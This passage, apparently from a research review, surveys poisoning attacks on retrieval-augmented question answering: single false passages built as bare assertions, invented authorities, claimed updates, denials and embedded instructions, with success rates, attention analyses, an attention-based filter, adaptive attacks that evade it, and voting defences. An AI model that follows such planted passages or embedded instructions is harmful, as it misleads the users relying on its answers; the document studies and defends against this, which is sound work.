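Clean passages can also lead a model to a specific wrong answer. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models true statements that did not apply to the question, such as a fact with a different scope. On questions that the models answered correctly without context, these statements led them to the expected wrong answer 29.26% of the time on average. The average is high partly because OLMo 2 13B was misled 72.79% of the time, while the other five models ranged from 16.40% to 26.07%. False statements that did apply to the question misled the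 six models 75.38% of the time. The season-one episode count in the *Chicago Fire* example is a true statement that does not apply to the question, and a larger context will tend to include more such statements.

More text also does not make a model more likely to report a conflict. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two conflicting facts in texts of about 1,000 and 25,000 words. In the shorter texts, the models almost always gave one answer without mentioning the other. In the longer texts, some models more often gave neither answer.

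Training can make the problem worse. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a language model with a 256,000-token context relied too heavily on supplied documents when all its synthetic long-context training consisted of questions about documents. To measure the effect, the developers built a test in which factual questions come with documents that don't contain the answer.

It is unclear how much newer models improve on those from 2024. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested several, though with misleading worked examples instead of retrieved passages, and found that more capable models were not reliably more resistant. The best performer, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave answers that matched reality 49.57% of the time and answers that matched the misleading context 40.43% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched reality only 13.56% of the time.

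A larger context can also interfere with other defences. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) tested a detector for poisoned documents among those retrieved. With five poisoned documents in the context, increasing the context from 5 documents to 20 raised the share of poisoned documents the detector caught from 88.13% to 99.36%. But the share of false alarms rose from 13.16% to 84.83%, and the time per question rose from 3.76 to 50 seconds.

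## Tests of what a single poisoned passage says

A question-answering model can reject one version of a false claim and accept another, even when the surrounding clean passages are the same. Several recent studies test this by planting one poisoned passage per question and varying its argument for the wrong answer.

*DenialRAG* makes the widest comparison, testing five kinds of passage on eight models with 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The retriever returns five passages, and an attack counts as successful if the wrong answer appears anywhere in the model's reply.

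### Five ways to support a wrong answer

The five kinds of passage differ in the support they offer:

- A bare assertion states the wrong answer as fact. This is the attack by Zou and colleagues, cut from five passages to one.
- An invented authority attributes the wrong answer to experts or institutions, as in *One Shot Dominance* (2025).
- A claimed update presents the correct answer as outdated and the wrong one as its replacement. This kind comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.
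- A denial names the correct answer, calls it a mistake and explains how the mistake arose.
- An embedded instruction tells the model to give the wrong answer and offers no evidence for it.

On *Natural Questions*, the attack success rates (ASR) were as follows:

| Model | Bare assertion | Invented authority | Claimed update | Denial | Embedded instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 87% | 77% | 89% | 50% |
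| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 83% | 66% | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 73% | 79% | 84% | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 65% | 83% | 79% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 51% | 44% | 55% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 60% | 82% | 69% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 38% | 76% | 44% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 48% | 60% | 60% | 34% |

Each figure is based on 100 questions, so it has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. The largest differences are well outside that margin. The ranking of the attacks changes from model to model. The embedded instruction was the weakest attack on Mistral-7B but the strongest on GPT-5.2, where it reached 99% on HotpotQA.

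Against GPT-5.5, adding an explanation made the poisoned passage more effective only when the explanation was that the facts had changed. On one question set, this claimed update succeeded on 76% of questions, compared with 46% for the bare assertion. The denial and the invented authority did no better than the bare assertion. The pattern was the same on the other two question sets, where the claimed update succeeded on 91% and 69% of questions and the bare assertion on 46% and 30%.

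Averaged over the three question sets, the denial's success rate rose from 52.3% on GPT-4o to 69.3% on GPT-5.2, then fell to 39.7% on GPT-5.5, so newer models were not consistently safer.

*DenialRAG* also groups the first three models and GPT-5-mini as "cost-tier" and compares them with the other four, which it calls "frontier". The denial fell the most between the two groups, from 83.5% to 53.2%, while the claimed update fell only from 76.5% to 64.7%. The paper suggests this is because a strong model can check a denial against its parametric knowledge but cannot use that knowledge to tell whether something has changed since training.

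That explanation is plausible, but it can't cover every case. One of Zhang and colleagues' questions was who hosted and won the first football World Cup. No recent event could change the answer from Uruguay to Brazil, yet GPT-4o mini accepted the supposed update. Some models seem to respond to a passage's claim to be newer even when the fact could not have changed.

### Taking the denial apart

To find out which part of the denial mattered, *DenialRAG* removed or altered one element of the passage at a time. The table gives the average ASR over four models (Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash):

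| Version of the passage | *Natural Questions* | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full passage | 79.0% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Short denial without the full explanation | 75.8% | 73.5% | 62.8% |
| Correct answer not named | 70.8% | 70.2% | 58.5% |
| Key terms of the question left out | 69.5% | 67.2% | 59.0% |
| Denial moved to the end | 65.0% | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| No denial | 58.5% | 64.2% | 52.0% |

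Removing the denial lowered ASR by an average of 17 points, more than any other change. A short denial had most of the same effect, so it did not take an elaborate story to make the models discount the correct answer.

In these tests, the attack was weaker when the poisoned passage didn't mention the correct answer, even though mentioning it could remind the model of what it already knows. A fusion-in-decoder (FiD) reader might behave differently, since the one that Chen, Zhang and Choi tested usually treated an answer that a passage denied as if the passage supported it.

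These figures depend both on whether the retriever finds the passage and on whether the passage changes the model's answer. Leaving out the question's key terms makes the passage harder to retrieve and may also make it seem less relevant to the model.

### One poisoned passage among nineteen clean ones

The context-size test in *DenialRAG* separates the two. It always includes the poisoned passage and fills the rest of the context with clean passages from the retriever. The questions come from *Natural Questions*, and the poisoned passage is the same for each question at every context size:

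| Context size (k) | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the poisoned passage alone) | 87% | 86% |
| 3 | 87% | 90% |
| 5 | 89% | 88% |
| 10 | 93% | 86% |
| 20 | 93% | 83% |

The pollution rate fell from 100% to 5%, but ASR barely changed. On Mistral-7B, adding nineteen clean passages did not reduce ASR. On Llama, ASR fell seven points from k = 3 to k = 20, which might be slight dilution or chance.

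*DenialRAG* kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, so the model must have been able to get the correct answer from the passages or its own knowledge. This makes the test harder for the attacker than the similar one by Su and colleagues, in which the clean passages often lacked the answer.

In the weighted-support model, the poisoned passage would need a large weight advantage to produce these results. If four of the nineteen clean passages stated the correct answer and all weights were equal, the poisoned passage would have 20% of the support. To reach 83%, it would need about 20 times the weight of each of those four, which corresponds to a score gap of about 3.

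A second test kept the context at five passages and moved the poisoned one:

| Position of the poisoned passage | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 93% | 92% |
| Second | 93% | 89% |
| Third | 94% | 89% |
| Fourth | 95% | 90% |
| Fifth | 93% | 93% |

The position of the poisoned passage made almost no difference, so reordering the five passages would not have protected these models. The result may not hold for long contexts, where models tend to use information in the middle less.

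Both tables include a context of five passages, one of them poisoned, but Mistral-7B's rate was 89% in the first test and at least 93% at every position in the second. Differences of about five points may therefore be noise.

The poisoned passage was always included in the context, so it did not have to outrank other passages to get there. The test therefore measures harm per exposed question, which is the right quantity for detecting dilution. It does not measure how often an attack would succeed in a working system, where exposure also depends on k, the number of passages retrieved.

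Zhang and colleagues ran a test with that competition in place. Their retriever had to find each claimed update among 2.7 million texts for Natural Questions and 8.8 million for MS-MARCO. They report that the attack succeeded at similar rates as the context grew from 5 passages to 30. With five passages, the retriever already returned the poisoned text for 95% to 99% of questions, so retrieving more passages could barely increase exposure. A large fall in harm per exposed question would therefore have lowered the success rate, whereas rising exposure could have hidden such a fall in the experiment by Pan and colleagues.

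*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 100 passages with Llama 3 8B as the reader. It compared an invented authority and a simple claimed update with its own attack, a longer claimed update that invents both the events behind the change and a list of institutions that accept it. As the number of passages grew, success rates changed differently for different attacks, though the paper warns that part of a very long context may have been cut off.

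Their set-up makes this a weak test of dilution. For *Natural Questions*, the corpus held only 115 to 127 clean passages for 100 questions, plus one poisoned document per question, so a context of 100 passages would contain almost half of the corpus. With little more than one relevant clean passage per question, going from 5 passages to 100 mostly adds text about other questions, including the false documents written for them. In the weighted-support model, such text should not change the balance between the true answer and the false one.

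### Why true passages may not count against an explanation

A claimed update or a denial can weaken the effect of clean passages in a way that a bare assertion cannot. Ten passages giving the same answer would normally be good evidence for it. But if a model accepts the claim that older sources all repeat an outdated answer, those ten passages become weak evidence and ten more would add almost nothing, because if that claim is true, they would appear whether or not the answer is still correct.

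In terms of the weighted-support model, the explanation reduces the weight of every answer-bearing passage. Let r be the fraction of their weight that remains. With one poisoned passage and g answer-bearing ones, the wrong answer's share becomes

$$\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + r\,g}.$$

If r stays fixed, adding true passages still lowers the wrong answer's share of the support, but more slowly. With equal scores and r = 0.1, the wrong answer has 71% of the support against four true passages and 37% against seventeen. If r falls as more of the expected disagreement appears, that share may stop falling.

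*One Shot Dominance* contains the closest thing to a test of this. Instead of varying k, it varies the ratio of true documents to false ones, using 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. The plain false documents are genuine ones with the answer changed. The others add an authority's endorsement and a recent date. The table gives ASR:

| True documents per false one | GPT-3.5, plain | GPT-3.5, authority | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, authority | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, authority |
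| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.6% | 71.7% | 41.1% | 55.4% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 52.1% | 16.2% | 40.2% | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 47.0% | 16.8% | 42.9% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

Averaged over the three models, the success rate of plain false documents fell from 32% to 13% and then to 9%. For the documents with an endorsement, it fell from 61% to 45% and stayed there when the ratio rose to three to one.

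Fixed weights would not produce that levelling off. If we treat the one-to-one rates as shares of support, three true documents should have reduced the average to 14% for plain documents and 34% for endorsed ones. The actual averages were 9% and 45%. With only 118 questions, the gap for endorsed documents is suggestive at best, but it is in the direction we would expect if the endorsement and the recent date led the models to discount the true documents.

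The contrast was larger when Zhang and colleagues added five model-written passages stating the correct answer to each *Natural Questions* item and retrieved ten passages. The bare assertion's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, but the claimed update's fell only from 95% to 81%. Correct passages therefore dilute a poisoned one much less when it gives a reason to ignore them.

The effect does not seem to depend on particular words. Zhang and colleagues deleted four telling words from their passages, one at a time, and the attack success rate never fell by more than six points. A filter that looks for such words would probably miss many versions of the claim.

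### Replies that mention the false answer to reject it

*DenialRAG* and *One Shot Dominance* both use substring scoring, which counts an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply. If the attacker wanted the model to say that a season had 24 episodes, the reply "The season had 23 episodes, although one source claims 24" would count as a success, even though the model gave the correct answer and identified the false claim.

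This error is most likely when a model writes long replies and the passage gives it a reason to discuss two answers. Some of GPT-5.5's 76% for the claimed update may come from such replies. GPT-5.2's high rates for the embedded instruction could also be inflated if the model sometimes quoted the instruction while declining to follow it. Checking either possibility would require more than the substring scores.

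Substring scoring can also miss successful attacks when the model words the false answer differently. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a judgment by GPT-4o mini and with their own reading of the replies, using MS-MARCO:

| Attack | Substring | Model as judge | Human reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare assertion | 58% | 69% | 73% |
| Claimed update | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Embedded instruction | 88% | 87% | 87% |

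Here substring scoring mostly undercounted, by far the most for the bare assertion. The claimed update led the bare assertion by 35 points under substring scoring but by 23 under human reading. The models in this test were told to answer briefly, which left little room to mention a false answer and reject it. The balance of errors could be different with longer replies.

Lu and colleagues used a stricter rule. They counted an attack as a success only if the reply presented the false claim as true and the model had not already given that answer before the attack. A reply that mentioned the claim to refute it counted as a failure. Another language model judged the replies. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 285 of 300 replies, and it mistook failures for successes nearly as often as successes for failures.

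Under this rule, the bare assertion succeeded on 22% to 46% of questions, depending on the model and question set, while the attack by Lu and colleagues succeeded on 61% to 91%. Substring scoring therefore does not fully account for the advantage of giving an explanation. However, this test used four models with at most 8 billion parameters each, so it does not resolve the doubt about GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

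The rankings among the more elaborate attacks are much less certain. Lu and colleagues report that their attack beat the best alternative by up to 11 points. But its success rate with Llama 3 8B on *Natural Questions* was 88% in the main comparison and 71% in a later test with the same stated settings. Each result came from a single run, and the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions.

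Rates also differ widely between papers. With GPT-4o, *Natural Questions* and five passages, Zhang and colleagues report 85% for the claimed update, while *DenialRAG* reports 44% for the same kind of attack. For the invented authority, *One Shot Dominance* reports 81% and *DenialRAG* 51%. Both papers used substring scoring for the invented authority, so the scoring method cannot explain that gap.

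The choice of questions may explain part of it. *DenialRAG* kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, so that ordinary mistakes would not count as successful attacks. But this also removed questions for which the model had no good evidence or knowledge, and those are probably the easiest to attack. The rate for GPT-5.5 over all questions could therefore be higher than the 76% measured on the questions that were kept.

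### Matching the question and the limits of memory

In these studies, a model tends to give the answer from a single poisoned passage when that passage closely matches the question, explains why other sources differ, and covers something about which the model has little built-in knowledge.

*One Shot Dominance* shows why the match matters by testing the parts of its attack separately. On *Natural Questions*, with GPT-4o, the results were:

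| Passage | Retrieved in the top five | ASR | Success when retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare assertion | 97% | 44% | 45% |
| Endorsement by an authority only | 65% | 48% | 74% |
| Account covering every part of the question | 93% | 64% | 69% |
| Both | 94% | 81% | 86% |

(The last column divides ASR by the retrieval rate, on the assumption that the model would rarely have given the false answer without the passage.)

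The endorsement was persuasive but often failed to reach the question-answering model. The account that covered every part of the question reached the model far more often and was also more persuasive than a bare assertion. The passage does not have to match the question word for word. When the researchers reworded the users' questions, the full attack's success rate on *Natural Questions* fell by at most four points on any of the six models.

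A high rank alone does not make an attack succeed, though. In Lu and colleagues' tests on *Natural Questions*, a poisoned document ranked first for 90% of questions under the bare assertion and 47% under their own attack. Yet with Llama 3 8B, the bare assertion succeeded on only 32% of questions, while their attack succeeded on 88%. The ranking figures count any poisoned document, including those meant for other questions, so they only roughly indicate how well each attack's passages ranked for the questions they targeted.

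All these attackers knew the question in advance. Chen, He and colleagues argue that this is rarely realistic, since an attacker usually cannot see what users ask. Their method predicts likely questions from a document. A passage written for a predicted question may match the user's actual question less closely and rank lower, in which case retrieving more passages would make it more likely to be included.

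The low success rates of plain false documents on questions GPT-3.5 could already answer suggest that a model's own knowledge gives some protection. Relevant conversation before the question can also help. In *One Shot Dominance*, three earlier rounds of discussion on the subject reduced the full attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 on *Natural Questions* from 74% to 57%, and reduced the bare assertion's from 54% to 24%. The researchers suggest that the earlier discussion may have contained support for the correct answer.

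A poisoned passage is harder for a model to resist when it claims that something has changed, because the answer the model learned in training may be out of date. Operators often add retrieval so that a model will use facts newer than its training data. A model that rejected every claimed update would resist this attack but also ignore genuine corrections.

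## Measurements of attention across passages

The weighted-support model explains many of these results using weights that nobody observed directly. The closest thing to these weights that researchers can measure inside a reader is attention. They can record how much attention each passage receives and compare poisoned passages with clean ones.

### An attention score for each passage

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, defined a score for fusion-in-decoder (FiD) readers. They look at the decoder as it produces the first token of the answer, and average its cross-attention scores over all the tokens in a passage, all the layers and all the heads (the attention units that work in parallel within a layer). If passage p has n tokens and the decoder has L layers with H heads each, the score is

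$$G(p) = \frac{1}{n\,L\,H} \sum_{j \in p} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{j,l,h},$$

where α is the score of token j before softmax turns the scores into shares.

A reader given 100 passages from the retriever DPR had an exact match (EM) score of 48.2. With only DPR's top ten passages, EM fell to 42.9, but with the ten passages that had received the most attention, it was 46.8. The other ninety passages added only 1.4 points. This is a discouraging sign for the idea that extra passages dilute poisoned ones, although the corpus was clean and repetition could still help when passages conflict.

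Izacard and Grave then trained a retriever to imitate the reader's attention. They used softmax to turn the reader's scores for a question's passages into shares, did the same with the retriever's scores, and adjusted the retriever to bring the two sets of shares closer. They then used the improved retriever to fetch new passages, trained the reader on those, and repeated the cycle.

On *Natural Questions*, two rounds of training that started with passages from BM25 raised the share of questions with the answer in the top 20 passages from 59.3% to 80.4%, and exact match from 41.2 to 47.9. Three rounds that started with a language model with no retrieval training raised that share from 4.8% to 67.8%. Nobody had labelled the passages that contained the answer, so the reader's attention must have supplied much of that information. *Scaling Down, LiTting Up* (2023) uses the same kind of score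 to rerank passages without training a retriever on it.

Attention therefore tracks how useful a passage is for producing an answer. In a clean corpus, that answer is usually true, but a passage that states a false answer just as directly could receive a similar attention score.

### Readers trained on richer and poorer contexts

How a FiD reader spreads its attention depends on the passages it was trained on. Akimoto and colleagues distinguished the quantity of those passages from their quality, which is the share that are relevant. They counted a passage as relevant if it contained an accepted answer and another question-answering model could extract that answer from it, and as irrelevant if it contained no accepted answer.

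The contexts for Natural Questions had 10, 25 or 60 passages, of which one, two or three were relevant. For TriviaQA, up to ten were relevant. Each FiD reader was trained on one combination and tested on the others.

On test contexts of any given quality, the most accurate readers were generally those trained on contexts of similar quality. The table gives EM on *Natural Questions* for three readers trained on ten passages each. Every test context contains three relevant passages, and the rest are irrelevant:

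| Relevant passages in training | Tested on 10 passages | Tested on 25 | Tested on 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 10 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 70.3 |
| 2 of 10 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 63.5 |
| 3 of 10 | 93.0 | 78.8 | 48.0 |

Adding fifty irrelevant passages lowered the first reader's score by 18 points and the last reader's by 45. The drops could be even larger on *TriviaQA*. A reader trained on contexts of ten relevant passages scored 98.8 on similar contexts, but 18.0 when one passage in ten was relevant. A reader trained with one relevant passage in ten scored 99.2 on the first test and 70.9 on the second.

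The number of training passages mattered much less when the share of relevant passages stayed the same. On *TriviaQA* contexts with 10 relevant passages out of 60, a reader trained on 6 passages scored 94.4 and one trained on 60 scored 93.5, with a sixth of the training passages relevant in both cases. A reader trained on the top 5 retrieved passages may therefore do poorly with 100 more because a smaller share of them is relevant than because the list is longer.

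Mixed training avoided most of these losses. With ten passages from *Natural Questions*, a reader trained on an equal mixture of the three quality levels scored within 2.3 points, at every level, of the reader trained only on that level.

### Correcting the attention

Akimoto and colleagues found that readers trained on contexts with fewer relevant passages attended more selectively. They added up the attention from the first answer token to each passage, this time after softmax. In the first six of the decoder's twelve layers, the attention was fairly even. In the ninth layer, with three relevant passages among sixty, the relevant ones received 21.8% of the attention from the reader trained on one relevant passage in ten and 11.3% from the reader trained on three in ten. An even spread would have given them 5%.

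To test whether this difference affected the answers, the researchers overrode the attention at test time, giving every reader the same ratio of attention on a relevant passage to attention on an irrelevant one. The readers' scores moved closer together, so selectivity explained part of the difference in accuracy.

They then devised a correction that needs no retraining and no knowledge of which passages are relevant. If w is a passage's share of the attention in one layer, its new share is

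$$w_i' = \frac{w_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j w_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature T above 1 spreads attention more evenly across passages, and a T below 1 concentrates it. For example, shares of 80% and 20% become 67% and 33% at T = 2, or 94% and 6% at T = 0.5. Akimoto and colleagues chose T on one half of the test questions and measured accuracy on the other half. Adjusting T improved accuracy when the test contexts differed in quality from the training contexts. Readers trained on poorer contexts needed a higher T, as one would expect if they were too selective.

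None of the passages in these experiments was poisoned, so any conclusion about poisoning is an inference. Training on ordinary retrieval results exposes a reader model to many irrelevant passages, which should teach it to ignore them. But it doesn't teach the model to favor a true passage over a false one that answers the question equally well.

More selective attention could make a poisoned passage stronger. If a poisoned passage has three times the weight of each of two passages containing the true answer, it has 60% of the support. Sharpening the attention with T = 0.5 would raise its share to 82%, while T = 2 would lower it to 46%, just behind the true answer. But T = 2 would also give more attention to irrelevant passages, which harms accuracy when there are many of them, so no single setting suits both problems.

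### Attention to a false passage in a prompt

In a prompted reader, researchers measure self-attention from the words of the answer back to the passages in the prompt, because the model has no separate decoder with cross-attention. *Unveiling the Magic* (2024) did this when it adapted attention-based retriever training to such models.

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, used attention to look for poisoned passages. They averaged it over layers and heads, added it up for each passage and expressed each sum as a percentage of the total for all passages. In some versions they counted only the five or ten tokens in each passage that received the most attention, so that longer passages would not automatically score higher.

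Each question had ten retrieved passages, usually with one poisoned. When all ten were clean, attention was spread fairly evenly across them, but a poisoned passage received far more than its neighbours. In successful attacks on Mistral-7B and Llama 2, the most-attended token in a poisoned passage received on average 2.6 to 6 times as much attention as the most-attended token in a clean one.

One question was how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família had been completed. The correct answer was five, but the poisoned passage gave the number as three. When Llama 2 answered "3", single tokens such as "3" and "6" in the poisoned passage each received more attention than many entire clean passages.

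These measurements probably exaggerate the usual difference. The token comparison covers only successful attacks, in which the model was writing words that appeared in the poisoned passage. The researchers also repeated the false text within the passage to strengthen the attack.

In Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, a smaller context with more poison showed a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 8B received five passages, two of them poisoned. To correct for length, the researchers divided the attention on each passage by its number of tokens, converted the results to shares, and calculated their entropy:

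$$H = -\sum_i w_i \log w_i.$$

Entropy is highest when every passage gets an equal share of the attention. For five passages, the maximum is 1.61, using natural logarithms. If two passages had 35% each and the other three had 10% each, the entropy would be 1.43. Ren and colleagues found significantly lower entropy in poisoned contexts, with more of the attention on the poisoned passages.

The model was also more confident in its poisoned answers, and those answers varied less when it was asked the same question ten times. A check for low-confidence or inconsistent answers would therefore miss these attacks.

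### What might happen with a hundred passages

Choudhary and colleagues always used ten passages and Ren and colleagues always used five, so their results do not show whether attention stays concentrated when the model is given more passages. If a single poisoned passage always received five times as much attention as each clean one, its share would fall from 36% among ten passages to 5% among a hundred, though it would still receive more attention than any other passage.

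The closest measurements come from Akimoto and colleagues, who measured FiD readers' attention to relevant passages rather than poisoned ones. For the reader trained on one relevant passage in ten, when the number of passages rose from 10 to 60, the three relevant passages' combined share of ninth-layer attention fell from 56.3% to 21.8%, while exact match (EM) fell by only a fifth. But each relevant passage went from getting about 3 times as much attention as an irrelevant one to about 5.3 times as much.

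A passage that receives a small share of attention can therefore still determine the answer when the other passages do not support a different one. A poisoned passage surrounded by neutral ones could do the same, so a fall in its share of attention would not by itself show that adding passages had protected the model.

### Position in the prompt

Passage order doesn't affect FiD readers, but it can affect prompted readers. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that accuracy depended on where the relevant document appeared, and that models often used information in the middle of a long context poorly.

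Position has mattered less in recent poisoning tests with short contexts. Choudhary and colleagues found that clean passages near the end received slightly more attention, but a poisoned passage stood out wherever it was. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) placed one poisoned document at the beginning, at the end, or at a random position in a list of five or ten. Their comparison of defences gave similar results for all three placements.

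Both groups mainly tested open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Position could matter more with a hundred passages, because the middle is much longer. If so, the order in which an operator lists the passages could affect how much weight the model gives a poisoned one.

### Removing the most-attended passage

Choudhary and colleagues turned their measurements into a filter. While the variance of the passages' attention scores is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the highest score and measures again. It also stops once it has removed as many passages as the operator thinks an attacker could have poisoned. In the main tests, that limit was one passage in ten.

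The table shows results on *Natural Questions* with one poisoned passage, a bare assertion of the kind used by Zou and colleagues. The clean passages came from either Google Search or Wikipedia. Accuracy is the percentage of replies that gave the correct answer without the attacker's:

| Reader and source | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, attacked and filtered | ASR | ASR, filtered |
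| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, Google | 62.0% | 52.0% | 52.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2, Google | 59.0% | 56.8% | 51.8% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o, Google | 61.2% | 56.4% | 58.8% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B, Wikipedia | 59.0% | 23.0% | 42.2% | 50.4% | 12.4% |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia | 46.0% | 26.2% | 32.4% | 48.0% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia | 47.4% | 28.6% | 38.6% | 34.6% | 5.4% |

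The filter reduced the attack success rate (ASR) in every row, but the source of the passages made a larger difference. With one poisoned passage in ten in both cases, Mistral gave the attacker's answer more than five times as often when the clean passages came from Wikipedia as when they came from Google. This suggests that the pollution rate alone does not determine the harm. Google's passages may have stated the correct answer more often or more directly, which would have to be true for the weighted-support hypothesis to explain the difference. The two sets of questions may also have differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

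The filter was less effective against Zhang and colleagues' claimed updates, which present the correct answer as outdated. On recent news questions, it reduced their ASR on Llama 2 from 63.4% to 38.8%, while the ASR of a simpler kind of misinformation fell from 22.0% to 2.4%.

Filtering also removes clean passages. On *Natural Questions* with Google results, the filter removed at least one passage from 36% of the sets that contained no poison. This did little harm when other passages repeated the answer. But if only one passage states the correct answer, it may receive the most attention and be removed. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that at least two clean passages support the correct answer. Retrieving more passages can help by supplying the second.

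However, the filter's threshold would need adjusting for a larger context. Its main setting was a variance of 26.2. If all but one of the passages receive equal attention, the remaining passage reaches that variance with about 25% of the total attention when there are ten passages, and about 52% when there are a hundred. A poisoned passage among a hundred could determine the answer with much less than 52%, and the filter would not remove it.

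The filter also becomes less reliable as the number of poisoned passages grows, because they share the attention and each stands out less. When four of ten passages were poisoned with bare assertions, the average attack success rate after filtering was 32.67% on multiple-choice news questions.

### When the attacker expects the filter

Choudhary and colleagues also tested the filter against attackers who know about it. They searched for versions of the poisoned passage that still produced the false answer but spread attention more evenly. Against the filter, these passages had an average attack success rate of 22%, and a maximum of 35%.

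Each test used only 20 questions, chosen mainly because earlier attacks had succeeded on them, so these rates are not comparable with those for the full question sets. The search averaged about two to five hours per question and required access to the model and to the exact clean passages it would receive. Most attackers would not have this access. Adding or replacing clean passages might make a poisoned passage fitted to the original ones easier to detect, but the researchers did not test this.

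Even if the attack is impractical, the result shows that a poisoned passage can control the answer while the attention it receives stands out less. An even spread of attention therefore does not prove that the passages are harmless.

### Attention and influence

A model can also attend to a poisoned passage that doesn't change its answer. Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect poisoned contexts from attention patterns. Given one poisoned and one clean context, it ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious 83% to 93% of the time, depending on the question set. It still worked well when the attack had failed, though better when it had succeeded. A single method produced all the poisoned passages, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise their style.

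Choudhary and colleagues say they do not treat attention as a causal measure, and their test with GPT-4o shows why this caution is needed. They could not see GPT-4o's attention, so they used Mistral-7B's to choose which passage to remove. This worked, although Mistral's attention cannot have caused GPT-4o's answer. Mistral's attention probably identified the passage whose wording best matched the false answer.

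Removing a passage shows whether the answer depended on it, but not whether attention was the reason. Chen and colleagues' alterations have a similar limit, since altering passages chosen by retrieval score did about as much damage as altering those chosen by attention. Akimoto and colleagues tested attention more directly by changing it and leaving the passages alone. They showed that attention affects a FiD reader's accuracy, but did not test this with false passages.

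Dekel and colleagues instead blocked a prompted reader's attention between passages, which normally lets each passage influence how the model processes later ones. They still let the question and the answer attend to every passage, and report that the change substantially reduced ASR and often improved accuracy under attack, including with a single poisoned document.

Some of a poisoned passage's influence therefore seems to come from changing how the model interprets the clean passages. Measurements of attention from the answer to each passage would not capture this, because the answer might attend mostly to a clean passage whose internal representation the poisoned one had already altered. Extra clean passages would then protect the model less than one would expect from their share of attention.

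Blocking attention between passages makes a prompted reader more like FiD, which encodes each passage separately. This cannot be a complete defence, because FiD readers also give false answers when poisoned passages reach the decoder. Blocking attention also lowered accuracy on clean passages until Dekel and colleagues briefly trained the model further.

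## Tests of readers that answer from separate passages and vote

A voting reader answers separately from each passage, or each small group of passages, and then combines the answers. This separates the passages more than blocking attention between them does, because a model with blocked attention still uses all of them together when it writes its answer.

Answering from each passage separately and then voting limits the influence of any one passage. In the weighted-support model, a poisoned passage that scores two points higher than each of four answer-bearing passages has 65% of the support, but only 20% if each passage gets one vote. A claimed update or a denial also has much less effect, because the model doesn't see the explanation while reading the other passages. Each extra answer-bearing passage therefore adds a full vote, which rarely happens in the readers discussed so far.

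Reading passages separately isn't enough to protect a model if some passages' votes count more than others. The original RAG model also reads each passage separately, but a poisoned passage can still determine the answer by ranking first.

### How many correct votes are enough

Suppose that g of the retrieved passages lead the reader to the correct answer and that it abstains on all the others. An attacker then gets m poisoned passages into the list. In the worst case, each of them pushes out a passage that would have produced a correct vote, which leaves g − m correct votes against m false ones. The correct answer wins only if

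$$g - m > m, \quad\text{or}\quad g > 2m.$$

With g = 4, one poisoned passage loses the vote three to one, and two force a tie. A tie may be enough for an attacker who wants to stop the system from answering.

The attacker does less damage if the poisoned passages push out only passages on which the reader would have abstained. The correct answer then needs just one vote more than the false one:

| Poisoned passages (m) | Correct votes needed if they replace correct ones | Correct votes needed if they replace abstentions |
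| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 10 | 21 | 11 |

Retrieving more passages helps in the worst case only if it adds more than two correct votes for each additional poisoned passage. For example, the correct answer is safe if a list of ten has four correct votes and one poisoned passage. If a list of fifty has eight correct votes and four poisoned passages, the attacker can force a tie, even though the number of correct votes has doubled. If the attacker has planted only one passage and it is already in the list of ten, the longer list can add only correct votes or wrong votes from unpoisoned passages.

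Chen and colleagues found that, on average, 16.7 of the first hundred passages retrieved for a *Natural Questions* question contain the answer. If the reader found the answer in each one, that would be enough to outvote eight poisoned passages even in the worst case. But they also found that 27% of questions have no passage containing the answer among the first five, and 11% have none among the first hundred. On those questions, a single false vote could win because there would be no correct votes against it.

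### Five groups of ten passages

Pan and colleagues tried a simple version, which they call divide-and-vote, in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*. They sorted the passages into groups by relevance, had a reader answer from each group, and chose the most common answer. With n groups and answers a₁ to aₙ, the winner is

$$a_v = \arg\max_{a_j} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j],$$

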